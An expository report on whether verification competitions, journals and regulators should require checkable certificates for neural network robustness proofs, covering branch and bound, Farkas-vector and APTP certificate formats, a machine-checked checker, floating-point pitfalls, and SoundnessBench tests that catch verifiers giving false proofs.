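# Requiring checkable certificates for neural network robustness claims

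## Robustness claims and the tools that check them

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove what a trained network will do on every input in some range, including inputs nobody has tried. Much of this work is about robustness, or whether a small change to an input can change the network's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes how an adversary can usually make an image classifier put a photograph in a different class by altering the photo so slightly that it looks the same to a person.

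A verifier is a program that tries either to find such an alteration for a given network and input, or to prove that none exists. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on the altered input, but there is normally no such test for a report that none exists. Some researchers therefore want verifiers to supply a certificate with these reports, consisting of data that a small, separate program can check. The question is whether verification competitions, scientific journals and regulators should require one.

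### What a robustness claim covers

The simplest networks that verifiers handle, and the ones that most of the theory concerns, are feed-forward ReLU networks. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer skips the ReLU and gives one score per class, and the highest score is the prediction. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write this as

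$$z_1 = x, \qquad \hat z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i, \qquad z_i = \max(\hat z_i, 0), \qquad f(x) = \hat z_l .$$

Everything in this network is linear except the ReLUs, and each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. Verifiers rely heavily on this.

A robustness claim is the statement that every input within a stated distance of a given input gets an acceptable output from a given network. In the standard version the distance is the max-norm, the largest change to any single number in the input, and "acceptable" means that the predicted class stays the same. With $F(x)$ for the predicted class, the claim at $x$ with radius $\varepsilon$ is

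$$F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. A common radius is 2/255, which lets each number move up or down by as much as two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Even counting only whole steps, this allows about $5^{3072}$ variants of each image, far too many to test one by one.

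*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for networks of this kind. One convolutional network classifies 83.54% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved the claim at 2/255 for 66.04% of the test images and ran out of time on 6.58%. The network's certified accuracy is therefore 66.04%, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proved robustness. A network of the same design for the larger radius 8/255 has a certified accuracy of 35.49%. The word "certified" is a little misleading, because it does not imply that a certificate exists. The certified accuracies depend on α,β-CROWN having worked correctly thousands of times.

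### Two answers, one of them bare

Verifiers check a robustness claim by searching for a counterexample, an input within the radius that gets a different class. In logic, a set of constraints is satisfiable if some values meet all of them at once. A verifier therefore answers "sat" if a counterexample exists and "unsat" if none does, so an unsat answer means the claim holds. Li and colleagues describe the same search using a margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. The claim holds if the smallest margin in the region is above zero for every rival (nine for CIFAR-10).

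A sat answer comes with a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it once, without trusting the tool that found it. The exception is a borderline input whose class depends on how a particular machine rounds. An unsat answer is a claim about infinitely many inputs, and Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that it typically comes with no witness. They also note that researchers had already found multiple errors in verification tools.

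### How a verifier arrives at unsat

The basic technique is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer. In a toy network from Isac and colleagues, the first neuron computes ReLU$(x_1 - x_2)$, and the second multiplies that result by −2 and applies ReLU again to give the output. The query is whether the output can fall between 0.25 and 0.5 when $x_1$ lies between 2 and 3 and $x_2$ between −1 and 1. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between 1 and 4, so the first neuron's value does too. Multiplying by −2 gives a value between −8 and −2, which the second ReLU turns into 0. The output is therefore always 0, and the query is unsatisfiable (unsat).

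The limits are safe but can be slack. Suppose a network computes ReLU$(x)$ + ReLU$(-x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. Each term separately can reach 1, so simple limits allow an output of 2. In truth the two terms are never positive together and the output never exceeds 1. A verifier that has to show the output stays below 1.5 gets no answer from these limits. Splitting the problem helps. If $x$ is positive the second term is 0, if $x$ is negative the first is, and in both cases the limit drops to 1. (Tools that carry linear formulas from layer to layer, in place of bare intervals, would settle this toy without a split. On real networks they leave slack too.)

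Branch and bound is this splitting made systematic. In the account that *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) gives, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Compute a lower limit on the margin over the whole region. If it is above zero, the property holds and the search is over.
2. Otherwise choose a ReLU that could still be either on or off, and make two cases, one for each state.
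3. Compute limits again in each case, using the extra information. Close every case whose lower limit is above zero.
4. Keep splitting what remains. If every case closes, answer unsat. If some actual input turns up with a margin below zero, answer sat and output it.

The search can also run out of time without an answer. *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that $N$ ReLUs have up to $2^N$ on/off patterns, which is around $10^{90}$ for the field's oldest benchmark, a set of 300-neuron aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The method can still work because good limits show that many ReLUs are always on or always off within the region, and those need no split. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes this combination of computing limits and splitting as the basis of most modern verifiers, and Ladner and colleagues report that tools of this type, running on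 graphics processors, again performed best in 2026.

An "unsat" result can depend on thousands of cases, each closed because a computed number was above zero. An error in any one of those numbers can hide a counterexample.

### Attacks, noise and proofs

Papers report at least three different things as robustness, and only one of them is the output of such a search.

The easiest evidence to produce is a record of failed attacks. An attack such as projected gradient descent repeatedly nudges an image in the direction that most increases the network's error, pulling it back whenever it leaves the allowed radius. "Robust accuracy" usually means accuracy under such an attack, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) stresses how much the figure depends on the attack's settings. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard on AutoAttack, a standard ensemble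 of attacks, because researchers' own evaluations tended to overestimate robustness. AutoAttack can also overestimate it. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, examined a defence that adds a dummy class for each real class, trains the network to assign attacked images to the dummy, and then counts the dummy as the real class. AutoAttack pushes an image out of its real class and into the matching dummy, so the prediction still counts as correct. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the defence scored 58.61% under AutoAttack but 29.52% under an attack that pushes images away from both classes. Failed attacks therefore give only an upper bound on robustness, which a better attack may lower.

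Randomised smoothing gives a statistical guarantee. Cohen and colleagues take any classifier, add random Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ to many copies of an input, and return the class that wins most often. They prove that if the winning class has probability at least $p$, with $p$ above one half, no change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$ the radius is about 1.16. The theorem is exact, but nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so practitioners estimate it. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes the usual procedure: a small batch of noisy copies picks the candidate class, and a much larger batch yields a lower confidence limit on $p$. According to *RRISE* (2026), this takes up to 100,000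 copies per image on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and more than 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time for 50,000 images.

The result differs from a robustness claim as defined above in three ways. It applies to the smoothed classifier, so the original network may still be fragile. Cohen and colleagues measure distance in the Euclidean norm, the square root of the summed squared changes. The guarantee may also be wrong with a small chosen probability, say one in a thousand. But the method works on networks far too large for branch and bound.

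Deductive proofs have no error rate. If the reasoning and arithmetic are right, the claim holds without exception. Branch and bound produces proofs of this kind, and some networks are designed to keep them short. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks whose output provably cannot change faster than the input, so the gap between the scores gives a safe Euclidean radius. They have scaled the design to between one and two billion parameters.

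In this report, "certificate" refers to the kind used with deductive proofs. Smoothing would need a different kind, which *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) expects to require formal libraries of probability theory. Other papers use the word more loosely. Yu and colleagues write that AutoAttack "certifies" the 58.61%, and *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) sorts verifiers by "certificate type", meaning the mathematical object a tool constructs as evidence, whether or not anyone else can check it.

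The same answer can also rest on different kinds of evidence. SobolBox, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, samples inputs, optimises from the most promising ones, and returns unsat if the outputs it has computed leave no room for a violation. An unsat answer reached this way is a failed attack, and the SobolBox team calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". The results list 204 of them in the same column as the branch-and-bound tools' answers.

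### What a certificate changes

A verifier is sound if it never returns unsat when a counterexample exists. The published algorithm may well be sound even if the program that implements it is not. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) name implementation bugs and floating-point rounding as the two main worries, and consider it typically infeasible to verify a whole verifier directly.

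Security engineers call everything that must be correct for an accepted result to be true the trusted computing base. For an unsat answer from α,β-CROWN without a certificate, it includes the tool's own code, the machine-learning library PyTorch, the graphics-processor software underneath and, on some benchmarks, the commercial optimiser Gurobi. The makers of vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, built their verifier in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It does not appear in the organisers' table of incorrect results, but a competition can catch a wrong unsat answer only where somebody has a counterexample.

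A certificate is data supplied with an unsat answer that lets another program, the checker, confirm the answer without trusting the verifier. For branch and bound, it is essentially a record of the splits, with a reason for closing each case. The trusted computing base then consists of the checker, the network description and claim that it reads, and the machinery that runs it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the benefit as having to verify only the checker. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* adds that the checker must be much simpler than the verifier and must itself give strong guarantees. Simplicity matters because a checker as complicated as the verifier would be just as hard to verify.

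If the checker is sound, a verifier's mistake can cause a rejection but not a false acceptance. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) shows this principle in z3, a general-purpose logic solver. Where the extended z3 cannot yet justify a step, it writes an explicit hole into the certificate, which always makes the check fail. The claim may still be true, but it remains unproved. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) applies the same separation of verifier and checker to neural networks. Its certificates use exact fractions, so the check involves no rounding.

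### The proposal

Under the proposal, an unsat answer would count only if it comes with a certificate that an independent checker accepts. Ladner and colleagues name requiring such certificates as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP, and the SAT Competition, for solvers of pure logic problems, already requires them. Journals and conferences that publish certified accuracies could also adopt the rule, as could the regulators or assessors who decide whether to approve products that contain neural networks.

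Competition organisers, publication venues and regulators could encourage, reward or require certificates. Encouraging certificates means accepting and publishing them while treating answers without them the same as before. Rewarding them means giving an advantage, such as extra points in a competition, a badge on a paper or a reduction in the other evidence a manufacturer must provide. Requiring them means treating an unsat answer without a certificate as no answer. Such an answer would score zero instead of ten points in VNN-COMP, the image would no longer count towards certified accuracy in a paper, and a manufacturer could not rely on the claim when seeking approval.

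Unlike the first two options, a requirement would rule out some existing tools. α,β-CROWN produced no certificates in Cordeiro and colleagues' 2025 comparison of tools, and it was credited with 1,982 unsat answers in the main track of the 2026 results. Under a strict rule, none of those answers, even the correct ones, would have scored without a certificate.

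## What a certificate contains and what checking it proves

A ReLU becomes linear once a verifier assumes it is on or off, so the justification in a certificate for closing a case is usually a contradiction between linear constraints. The Farkas lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, provides a compact way to write down such contradictions.

### The Farkas lemma

Suppose we want two numbers with $p \ge 1$, $q \ge 1$ and $p + q \le 1.5$. Adding the first two constraints gives $p + q \ge 2$, which contradicts the third, so no such numbers exist. By the Farkas lemma, whenever linear constraints have no common solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction. The weights form a Farkas vector. Finding them can take a long computation, but checking them takes only multiplication, addition and a comparison.

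Isac and colleagues adapt the lemma to Marabou, a verifier that uses the simplex algorithm, a classic method for solving problems with linear constraints. They put every quantity in the network into one list $V$: the inputs, the value entering each ReLU, the value leaving it, and the outputs. The layers give linear equations between these quantities, written $A V = 0$ with one row of $A$ per equation, and each quantity has a lower and an upper limit, written $l \le V \le u$. (A constant in a layer becomes an extra variable whose two limits coincide.) Exactly one of the following then holds:

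- some $V$ satisfies both $A V = 0$ and $l \le V \le u$;
- some vector $w$ satisfies $w^{\mathsf T} A V < 0$ for every $V$ with $l \le V \le u$.

The half of the lemma that a checker relies on has a one-line proof. If some $V$ within the limits satisfied $A V = 0$, then $w^{\mathsf T} A V$ would be zero rather than negative. A valid $w$ therefore rules out every solution, however the verifier found $w$. The other half, that a suitable $w$ exists whenever there is no solution, matters to people who write verifiers because it means that every linear contradiction has a certificate. The vector is also short, with one number per equation.

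To test $w$, a checker multiplies each equation by its weight and adds the results to get a single equation with 0 on the right. It then computes the largest value the left side can reach, using the upper limit of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower limit of each variable with a negative coefficient. If that value is below zero, the equation cannot hold.

### Proof trees

A Farkas vector covers one set of linear constraints. A verifier that splits the problem into cases needs a vector for each case, and Isac and colleagues arrange these in a proof tree. The root holds the original query. Each split gives a node two children, one with the constraints for "on" and one with those for "off". Each leaf holds a contradiction that may use any of the constraints on the path from the root. Some leaves need no vector because a split directly violates a limit, for example by setting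 a value to 0 when the query requires it to be at least 0.25.

The argument then runs from the leaves up to the root. If a node's children cover it and none of them contains a counterexample, the node contains none either. The children must cover the node because correct leaves prove nothing about an input that belongs to no leaf. They may overlap, however. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) states the split rule for cases that do not overlap, but soundness does not require this. A ReLU whose input is exactly 0 fits both "on" and "off", and checking it in both cases does not affect soundness.

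### A certificate checked by hand

Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and the output

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - x ,$$

and the claim that $z \le 0.25$. The claim is true with room to spare, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is just $x$ and the output is always 0. But a verifier that treats each ReLU separately has no rule for spotting this.

Write $a$ for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $b$ for $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The standard linear relaxation replaces an undecided ReLU with the smallest triangle that contains its graph. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, the source of the exact-fraction certificates mentioned earlier, gives the general formula. Here it yields

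$$a \ge 0,\quad a \ge x,\quad a \le \tfrac{x+1}{2}, \qquad b \ge 0,\quad b \ge -x,\quad b \le \tfrac{1-x}{2} .$$

Adding $a \le (x+1)/2$, half of $b \ge 0$ and half of $b \ge -x$ gives $a - b - x \le 0.5$. The constraints imply no tighter bound, because $x = 0$, $a = 0.5$, $b = 0$ satisfies all six and gives $z = 0.5$. The real network never produces those values, but the relaxation allows them, so the verifier has to split.

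To write the certificate in Marabou's form, introduce $s$ for the amount by which $a$ exceeds its input $x$, and $t$ for the amount by which $b$ exceeds its input $-x$. Neither is ever negative. The equations are

$$\text{(1)}\; a - x - s = 0, \qquad \text{(2)}\; b + x - t = 0, \qquad \text{(3)}\; a - b - x - z = 0 ,$$

and the limits at the root are $-1 \le x \le 1$, $0 \le a, b \le 1$, $0 \le s, t \le 2$ and $0.25 \le z \le 2$. The lower limit on $z$ expresses the search for a counterexample. (A real counterexample would need $z$ strictly above 0.25, so including 0.25 itself only makes the test stricter.) The extra variables are convenient because a split then changes limits and leaves the equations alone. If the ReLU $a$ is on, $s$ is 0, and if it is off, $a$ is 0.

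The certificate is a tree with one split, on the ReLU $a$, and a vector at each leaf. The checker goes through it as follows.

1. It compares the equations and limits at the root with the network and the claim. They match.
2. It looks at the root's children. One has $x \ge 0$ and $s = 0$, the other $x \le 0$ and $a = 0$. These are the two states of a ReLU in the query, so they cover every input.
3. At the leaf for $x \ge 0$ it finds the vector $(-1, 0, 1)$. Subtracting (1) from (3) gives $s - b - z = 0$. The left side is at most $0 - 0 - 0.25 = -0.25$, so the leaf passes.
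4. At the leaf for $x \le 0$ it finds $(0, 1, 1)$. Adding (2) and (3) gives $a - t - z = 0$. Again the left side is at most $0 - 0 - 0.25 = -0.25$, and the leaf passes.
5. No leaves remain, and the checker accepts.

The same two vectors would work with any positive number in place of 0.25, so they prove $z \le 0$ in both leaves.

If the leaf for $x \le 0$ is deleted, the claim is still true and the remaining vector is still correct, but the checker rejects the certificate at step 2 because the root has only one child and nothing covers the negative inputs. A buggy verifier might instead drop the split and attach the remaining vector $(-1, 0, 1)$ to the root. There $s$ can be as large as 2, so the left side of $s - b - z = 0$ can reach 1.75, and the checker rejects this certificate too. No other vector would work at the root, because the values $x = 0$, $a = 0.5$, $b = 0$, $s = 0.5$, $t =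 0$, $z = 0.5$ satisfy every equation and limit there, and by the Farkas lemma a system with a solution has no contradiction vector.

### Writing the certificate during the search

The simplex algorithm derives new equations by adding multiples of existing ones together. Isac and colleagues changed Marabou to store the weights that produce each derived equation from the original ones. When a derived equation conflicts with a limit, those weights are the Farkas vector, so the verifier needs no extra search to find it.

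A verifier may tighten limits many thousands of times in one run, each time building on earlier tightenings. Many of the results play no part in the final contradiction, so storing a separate proof for each would waste a lot of memory. Isac and colleagues instead store two vectors per variable, one explaining its current lower limit and one its current upper limit. They update these so that each refers directly to limits set by the query or by a split. In the example, at the leaf for $x \le 0$, equations (2) and (3) give $z = a - t$ and hence $z \le 0$, and the vector $(0, 1, 1)$ explains that new upper limit. The lower limit of 0.25 comes from the query, so its vector is zero. Subtracting it from the upper limit's vector leaves $(0, 1, 1)$, the vector in the certificate.

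Some deductions depend on the shape of the ReLU and do not follow from the linear equations alone. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. Such steps go into the tree as lemmas. Each lemma includes the rule it uses and vectors for the limits it starts from, and the checker accepts only rules from an agreed list. Developers who add a new kind of deduction to the verifier must therefore extend the list too, a real burden that grows with each new kind they add. Isac and colleagues had not managed to cover all of Marabou's deductions, and they ran their experiments with most of the uncovered ones turned off.

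### Recording only the splits

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025), in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, avoid that burden with a format called activation pattern tree proofs (APTP). An APTP certificate lists the leaves of the tree, each as a set of on/off assignments, and gives no reason why any of them is free of counterexamples. It also omits the network's weights, which the checker can read from the network file. For the example above, the core of the certificate would be two lines, one for the case where the ReLU $a$ has a negative input and one for the case where its input is non-negative.

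Their program, APTPchecker, has to find the missing reasons itself. It first confirms that the tree is well formed, so a certificate with one leaf deleted fails here as it does with Marabou. For each leaf it then builds a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables may only be 0 or 1, and asks the optimiser Gurobi whether the program has a solution. A ReLU with input $s$ between $l$ and $u$ and output $r$ becomes

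$$r \ge 0, \quad r \ge s, \quad r \le u\,\delta, \quad r \le s - l\,(1 - \delta), \quad \delta \in \{0, 1\} .$$

With $\delta = 0$ these constraints force the output to 0, and with $\delta = 1$ they force it to equal the input, so they describe the ReLU exactly. If a leaf fixes every undecided ReLU, only an ordinary linear program remains. Usually some ReLUs are still undecided, so Gurobi has to do some splitting itself.

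The two designs therefore use the tree differently. If we remove both leaves from the example, no Marabou certificate can exist for the root alone, as shown above. APTPchecker should still accept it, because the program for the root already describes both ReLUs exactly and Gurobi can work through the cases. The splits in an APTP certificate are closer to hints that divide the problem into pieces the optimiser can manage. Duong and colleagues use this to speed up checking. When a leaf is infeasible, APTPchecker tries the parent node, and if that is also infeasible, it skips the other child.

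In return, the format puts few demands on the verifier, which can compute its limits by any method, including on a graphics processor, as long as it can list its splits. Duong and colleagues adapted two leading tools, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, and APTPchecker confirmed most of the resulting proofs within its time limit. A rule that accepted APTP certificates would therefore not have to exclude α,β-CROWN, whereas a rule that required a Farkas vector at every leaf would demand much more work from α,β-CROWN's developers. The checker's coverage was still narrower than the competition's. It handled fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks but not residual ones, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer.

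The price is having to trust Gurobi. Duong and colleagues state this assumption openly. They note that proof checkers commonly take a few external tools for granted, and suggest running several solvers as a safeguard. The comparison with other checkers is a little generous. Gurobi is a large closed-source program that computes in floating point, and its verdict that a leaf is infeasible is an unsat answer without a certificate. APTP replaces one such answer about a hard problem with many about easier ones. That is an improvement, particularly since a bug in the verifier and a bug in Gurobi would have to coincide to let a false claim through. (α,β-CROWN itself uses Gurobi on some benchmarks, so the two are not always independent.)

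A tool could in principle expand an APTP certificate into one that needs only arithmetic to check. If a leaf is a linear program, a solver can supply a Farkas vector for it, and if it is not, further splits can reduce it to several leaves that are linear programs. The expansion would be slow, but it would only have to run once, and anyone could check the result afterwards.

### A checker with its own soundness proof

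The checker that Isac and colleagues wrote in C++ is much simpler than Marabou, but nobody had proved it correct. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. The theorems are about the same program that runs, which removes the risk that a correct proof describes slightly different code.

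Desmartin and colleagues prove that the checker is sound, meaning that if it returns unsat, the constraints at the root of the tree have no solution. This holds for every possible certificate, including ones from a broken or malicious verifier. The core result, for a single leaf, is that for any system of linear constraints $S$, certificate $c$ and point $x$, if the check of $c$ against $S$ succeeds, then $x$ does not satisfy $S$. They prove this first for general linear constraints, then for the constraints that come from a neural network, and finally connect it to the original query. They need only the easy half of the Farkas lemma, which states that a valid vector rules out solutions. They avoid matrices because earlier machine-checked proofs of the lemma in matrix form depended on large libraries.

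The soundness theorem rules out false acceptances, but a checker that rejected everything would also be sound. Experiments are therefore needed to show that the checker accepts valid certificates and runs fast enough to be practical.

The evidence for APTPchecker is weaker. Duong and colleagues give a written argument that the algorithm is correct, and they checked the program with CrossHair, a tool that explores the paths a Python program can take. They ran CrossHair on a version of about 100 lines that left out the optimisations and replaced Gurobi with a simple stand-in. It confirmed the required properties on the 58 paths it explored before the time limit but returned "unknown" overall, so the result is useful as testing but falls well short of a proof.

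The table sets out the trusted computing base in each case.

| | Marabou certificate, C++ checker | Marabou certificate, Imandra checker | APTP certificate, APTPchecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence at each leaf | Farkas vector | Farkas vector | None beyond the list of splits |
| Work per leaf | Multiply, add, compare | Multiply, add, compare | Solve a mixed-integer program |
| Arithmetic | Floating point | Exact | Floating point |
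| What a user has to trust | The checker's code and the C++ compiler | Imandra's prover and the system that runs its programs | About 800 lines of Python, and Gurobi |
| Grounds for trusting the checker | Small size | Machine-checked soundness theorem | Written argument, partial path exploration |

All three also depend on the constraints at the root. The Imandra theorem concerns a set of equations and limits, and someone has to check that these describe the right network. The easiest part to overlook is the limits on hidden neurons, which come from propagating the input range through the network before the tree begins. The 2022 version of Marabou also ran a preprocessing step before proof production started, and its certificates did not cover that step. Suppose a bug there recorded an upper limit of 0.1 for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, where the correct limit is 1. For a network whose output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$,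 the false claim that the output never exceeds 0.25 would then pass every later test, because $0.1 - 0.25$ is negative. APTPchecker computes such limits itself, so the verifier cannot corrupt them, but the code that computes them becomes part of the trusted computing base. Gokavarapu likewise notes that the mixed-integer constraints are exact only if $l$ and $u$ are valid. The remedy is to give each hidden limit its own certificate, or to have the checker recompute it with verified code.

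Even a correct root describes a network that computes with ideal real numbers, which the deployed program does not.

### Exact fractions and floating point

Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds each result to about 16 significant digits. Rounding can affect certificates in two places, with very different consequences.

A rounding error can make the verifier record a wrong Farkas vector. The checker then rejects the leaf, and the user loses only the certificate. Isac and colleagues measured how often this happens with Marabou, which returned 113 unsat answers on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, and 97 of the 113 certificates passed in full. The researchers then gave each rejected leaf to cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed all 77 as unsat in under 20 seconds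 each. So Marabou's answers were right, and only the evidence was faulty. Without this repair, however, a strict certificate requirement would have rejected 16 correct answers, or 14%. The repair need not add cvc5 to the trusted computing base, because a solver that produces its own proofs can supply the missing part of the tree.

Rounding inside the checker is more serious, since it can turn a rejection into an acceptance. Suppose the largest possible value of a left side is

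$$10^{16} + 1 - 10^{16} - 0.5 .$$

The true value is 0.5, so there is no contradiction. In standard double precision, $10^{16} + 1$ rounds to $10^{16}$, so the computed total is −0.5 and the checker accepts an invalid leaf. Such cancellations can happen when a vector contains very large weights. Marabou's C++ checker reduces this danger by avoiding division. The Imandra checker eliminates it by calculating exactly, but takes longer to run.

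Exact checking loses nothing in translation, because every floating-point weight in a network is already a fraction, with a power of two in the denominator. Gokavarapu builds a certificate format on this. The constraints take the form $A v \le b$, and the certificate for a leaf is a list of fractions $y$ that passes three tests:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y^{\mathsf T} A = 0, \qquad y^{\mathsf T} b < 0 .$$

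If some $v$ satisfied the constraints, multiplying them by $y$ would give $0 \le y^{\mathsf T} b < 0$, which is impossible. Multipliers can also certify a bound without a contradiction, as 1, ½ and ½ did for $z \le 0.5$ in the example. A verifier can attach a list of multipliers to each bound it tightens.

The middle test is hard to pass because the weighted constraints must cancel exactly, and converting a solver's rounded output into fractions will usually leave tiny remainders. The variant in Marabou tolerates small remainders because every variable has limits, so a small leftover coefficient adds only a small amount to the largest possible value. A sound exact checker can therefore accept slightly inaccurate vectors if the contradiction has some margin. Gokavarapu's two papers develop the theory and give small examples, and *Incremental Certificate Learning* only outlines a plan for tests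 on standard benchmarks, so it is not yet clear how often solvers would produce fractions that pass.

### Why some certificates have to be long

The evidence at a single leaf is always compact. Gokavarapu proves that a contradiction among constraints on $d$ variables never needs more than $d + 1$ non-zero multipliers. The full certificate can still be long, because the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Complexity theory gives a strong reason to doubt that any format can keep every certificate short.

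NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the evidence's length and the checking time grow at most like some fixed power of the problem's size. The class coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has such evidence. Asking whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is in NP, because the counterexample is the evidence. It is also NP-complete, meaning that every other problem in NP translates into it efficiently. If every unsat answer (no counterexample exists) had a short certificate that was quick to check, this problem would be in coNP as well, and so would every other problem in NP. Isac and colleagues conclude that the existence of such certificates would imply NP = coNP. Whether the two classes are equal is an open question, and most experts expect that they are not.

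This limit applies to Farkas vectors, APTP and any future format. A format can avoid it only by making the checker's work hard. APTP does this to some extent, since checking its proofs can require solving mixed-integer programs, which is NP-hard in general. In the extreme case, the certificate can be empty if the checker verifies the network from scratch.

The limit is a weaker objection to requiring certificates than it sounds, because it concerns the worst case as networks grow and does not show that the claims people actually verify need long certificates. More importantly, a branch-and-bound verifier that answers within a set time can visit only as many cases as that time allows, and the record of its search cannot have more leaves than the cases it visited. If every certificate for a claim were enormous, the verifier would not have reached an answer. The remaining practical question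 is how much space the record takes up and how long it takes to check.

### Certificates for simplified networks

Proving the claim for a smaller network can make the certificate smaller. Some verifiers already simplify the network to save time, a technique called abstraction. They merge neurons that behave alike and widen the result to allow for the error. Suppose a neuron's value always lies between 0.2 and 0.3 and enters the next layer with weight 2. A verifier can delete the neuron and add the interval [0.4, 0.6] to the next layer's input instead. For each input, the simplified network gives a range of outputs that always contains the original network's output. If no output in these ranges violates the claim, the original network satisfies it.

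A certificate for the simplified network alone would not be enough, because the simplification might contain a mistake. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a certificate in two parts. An ordinary proof tree shows that the simplified network has no counterexample, and a separate proof shows that its outputs contain those of the original. Marabou would produce the tree, and the simplification would come from CORA, a toolbox that computes the outputs a network can reach. If the simplified network does have a counterexample, the simplification may have introduced it. The method therefore tests it on the original network and, if it is not a counterexample there, restores some detail and tries again. To save effort, the verifier writes the certificate only after reaching an unsat answer.

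Elboher and colleagues expect this to shrink certificates considerably, but they describe the work as a foundation and had not yet implemented or measured it. Proof-producing verifiers currently do not support abstraction, so users who want a certificate have to give up that and some other optimisations, which slows the search.

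## Tests that catch verifiers giving wrong answers

Certificates are worth the extra work only if verifiers sometimes give false unsat answers. They do, but it is hard to measure how often. Showing that an unsat answer is false takes a counterexample, and most verifiers run a quick attack to look for one before they start the slower work of proving. If the attack succeeds, the verifier answers sat without running its proving code, so testing that code takes a counterexample that the attack misses, and usually nobody has one.

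### Planting counterexamples that attacks miss

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, got around this by training networks to contain counterexamples chosen in advance. The networks are small, and each input is a list of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers between −1 and 1, with one of two labels picked at random. For every network, the researchers took 20 inputs and left ten alone. For each of the other ten, they picked a point inside the allowed radius and trained the network to give the wrong answer there. Every number in that point differs from the original by at least 98% of the radius, so the point is near a corner of the allowed region.

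Training then has to satisfy two conflicting goals. The network must get the secret points wrong, and it must resist an attack that keeps searching for harmful changes around all 20 inputs. Zhou and colleagues needed two devices to make this work. For the secret points they used the penalty

$$\max\{0,\; f_{\text{right}} - f_{\text{wrong}} + 0.01\},$$

which drops to zero once the score of the wrong class is 0.01 ahead. A standard training loss would keep widening the lead, and that makes the point easier for an attack to find. They also trained on the 300 most recent attacks against each input, because resisting only the newest one tended to undo the resistance to earlier ones. In the four settings where they tried training on the newest attack alone, no counterexample stayed hidden. Without the 0.01 cap, about one in ten did at best.

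Finally, they ran much stronger attacks, including AutoAttack and 1,000 restarts of projected gradient descent with 5,000 steps each, and discarded every instance where an attack succeeded. Of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks, 206 remained. These are hard to find because they lie very close to correctly classified inputs. In one network with a radius of 0.5, the average distance from a planted point to the nearest correctly classified input was about 0.00026.

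Any unsat answer on these 206 instances is false. With 100 seconds per instance, the verifiers gave the following numbers of false proofs.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 of 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 of 206 | Average pooling |
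| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 | Tanh (10), vision transformers (19) |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 | None (does not support vision transformers) |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | None (does not support vision transformers) |

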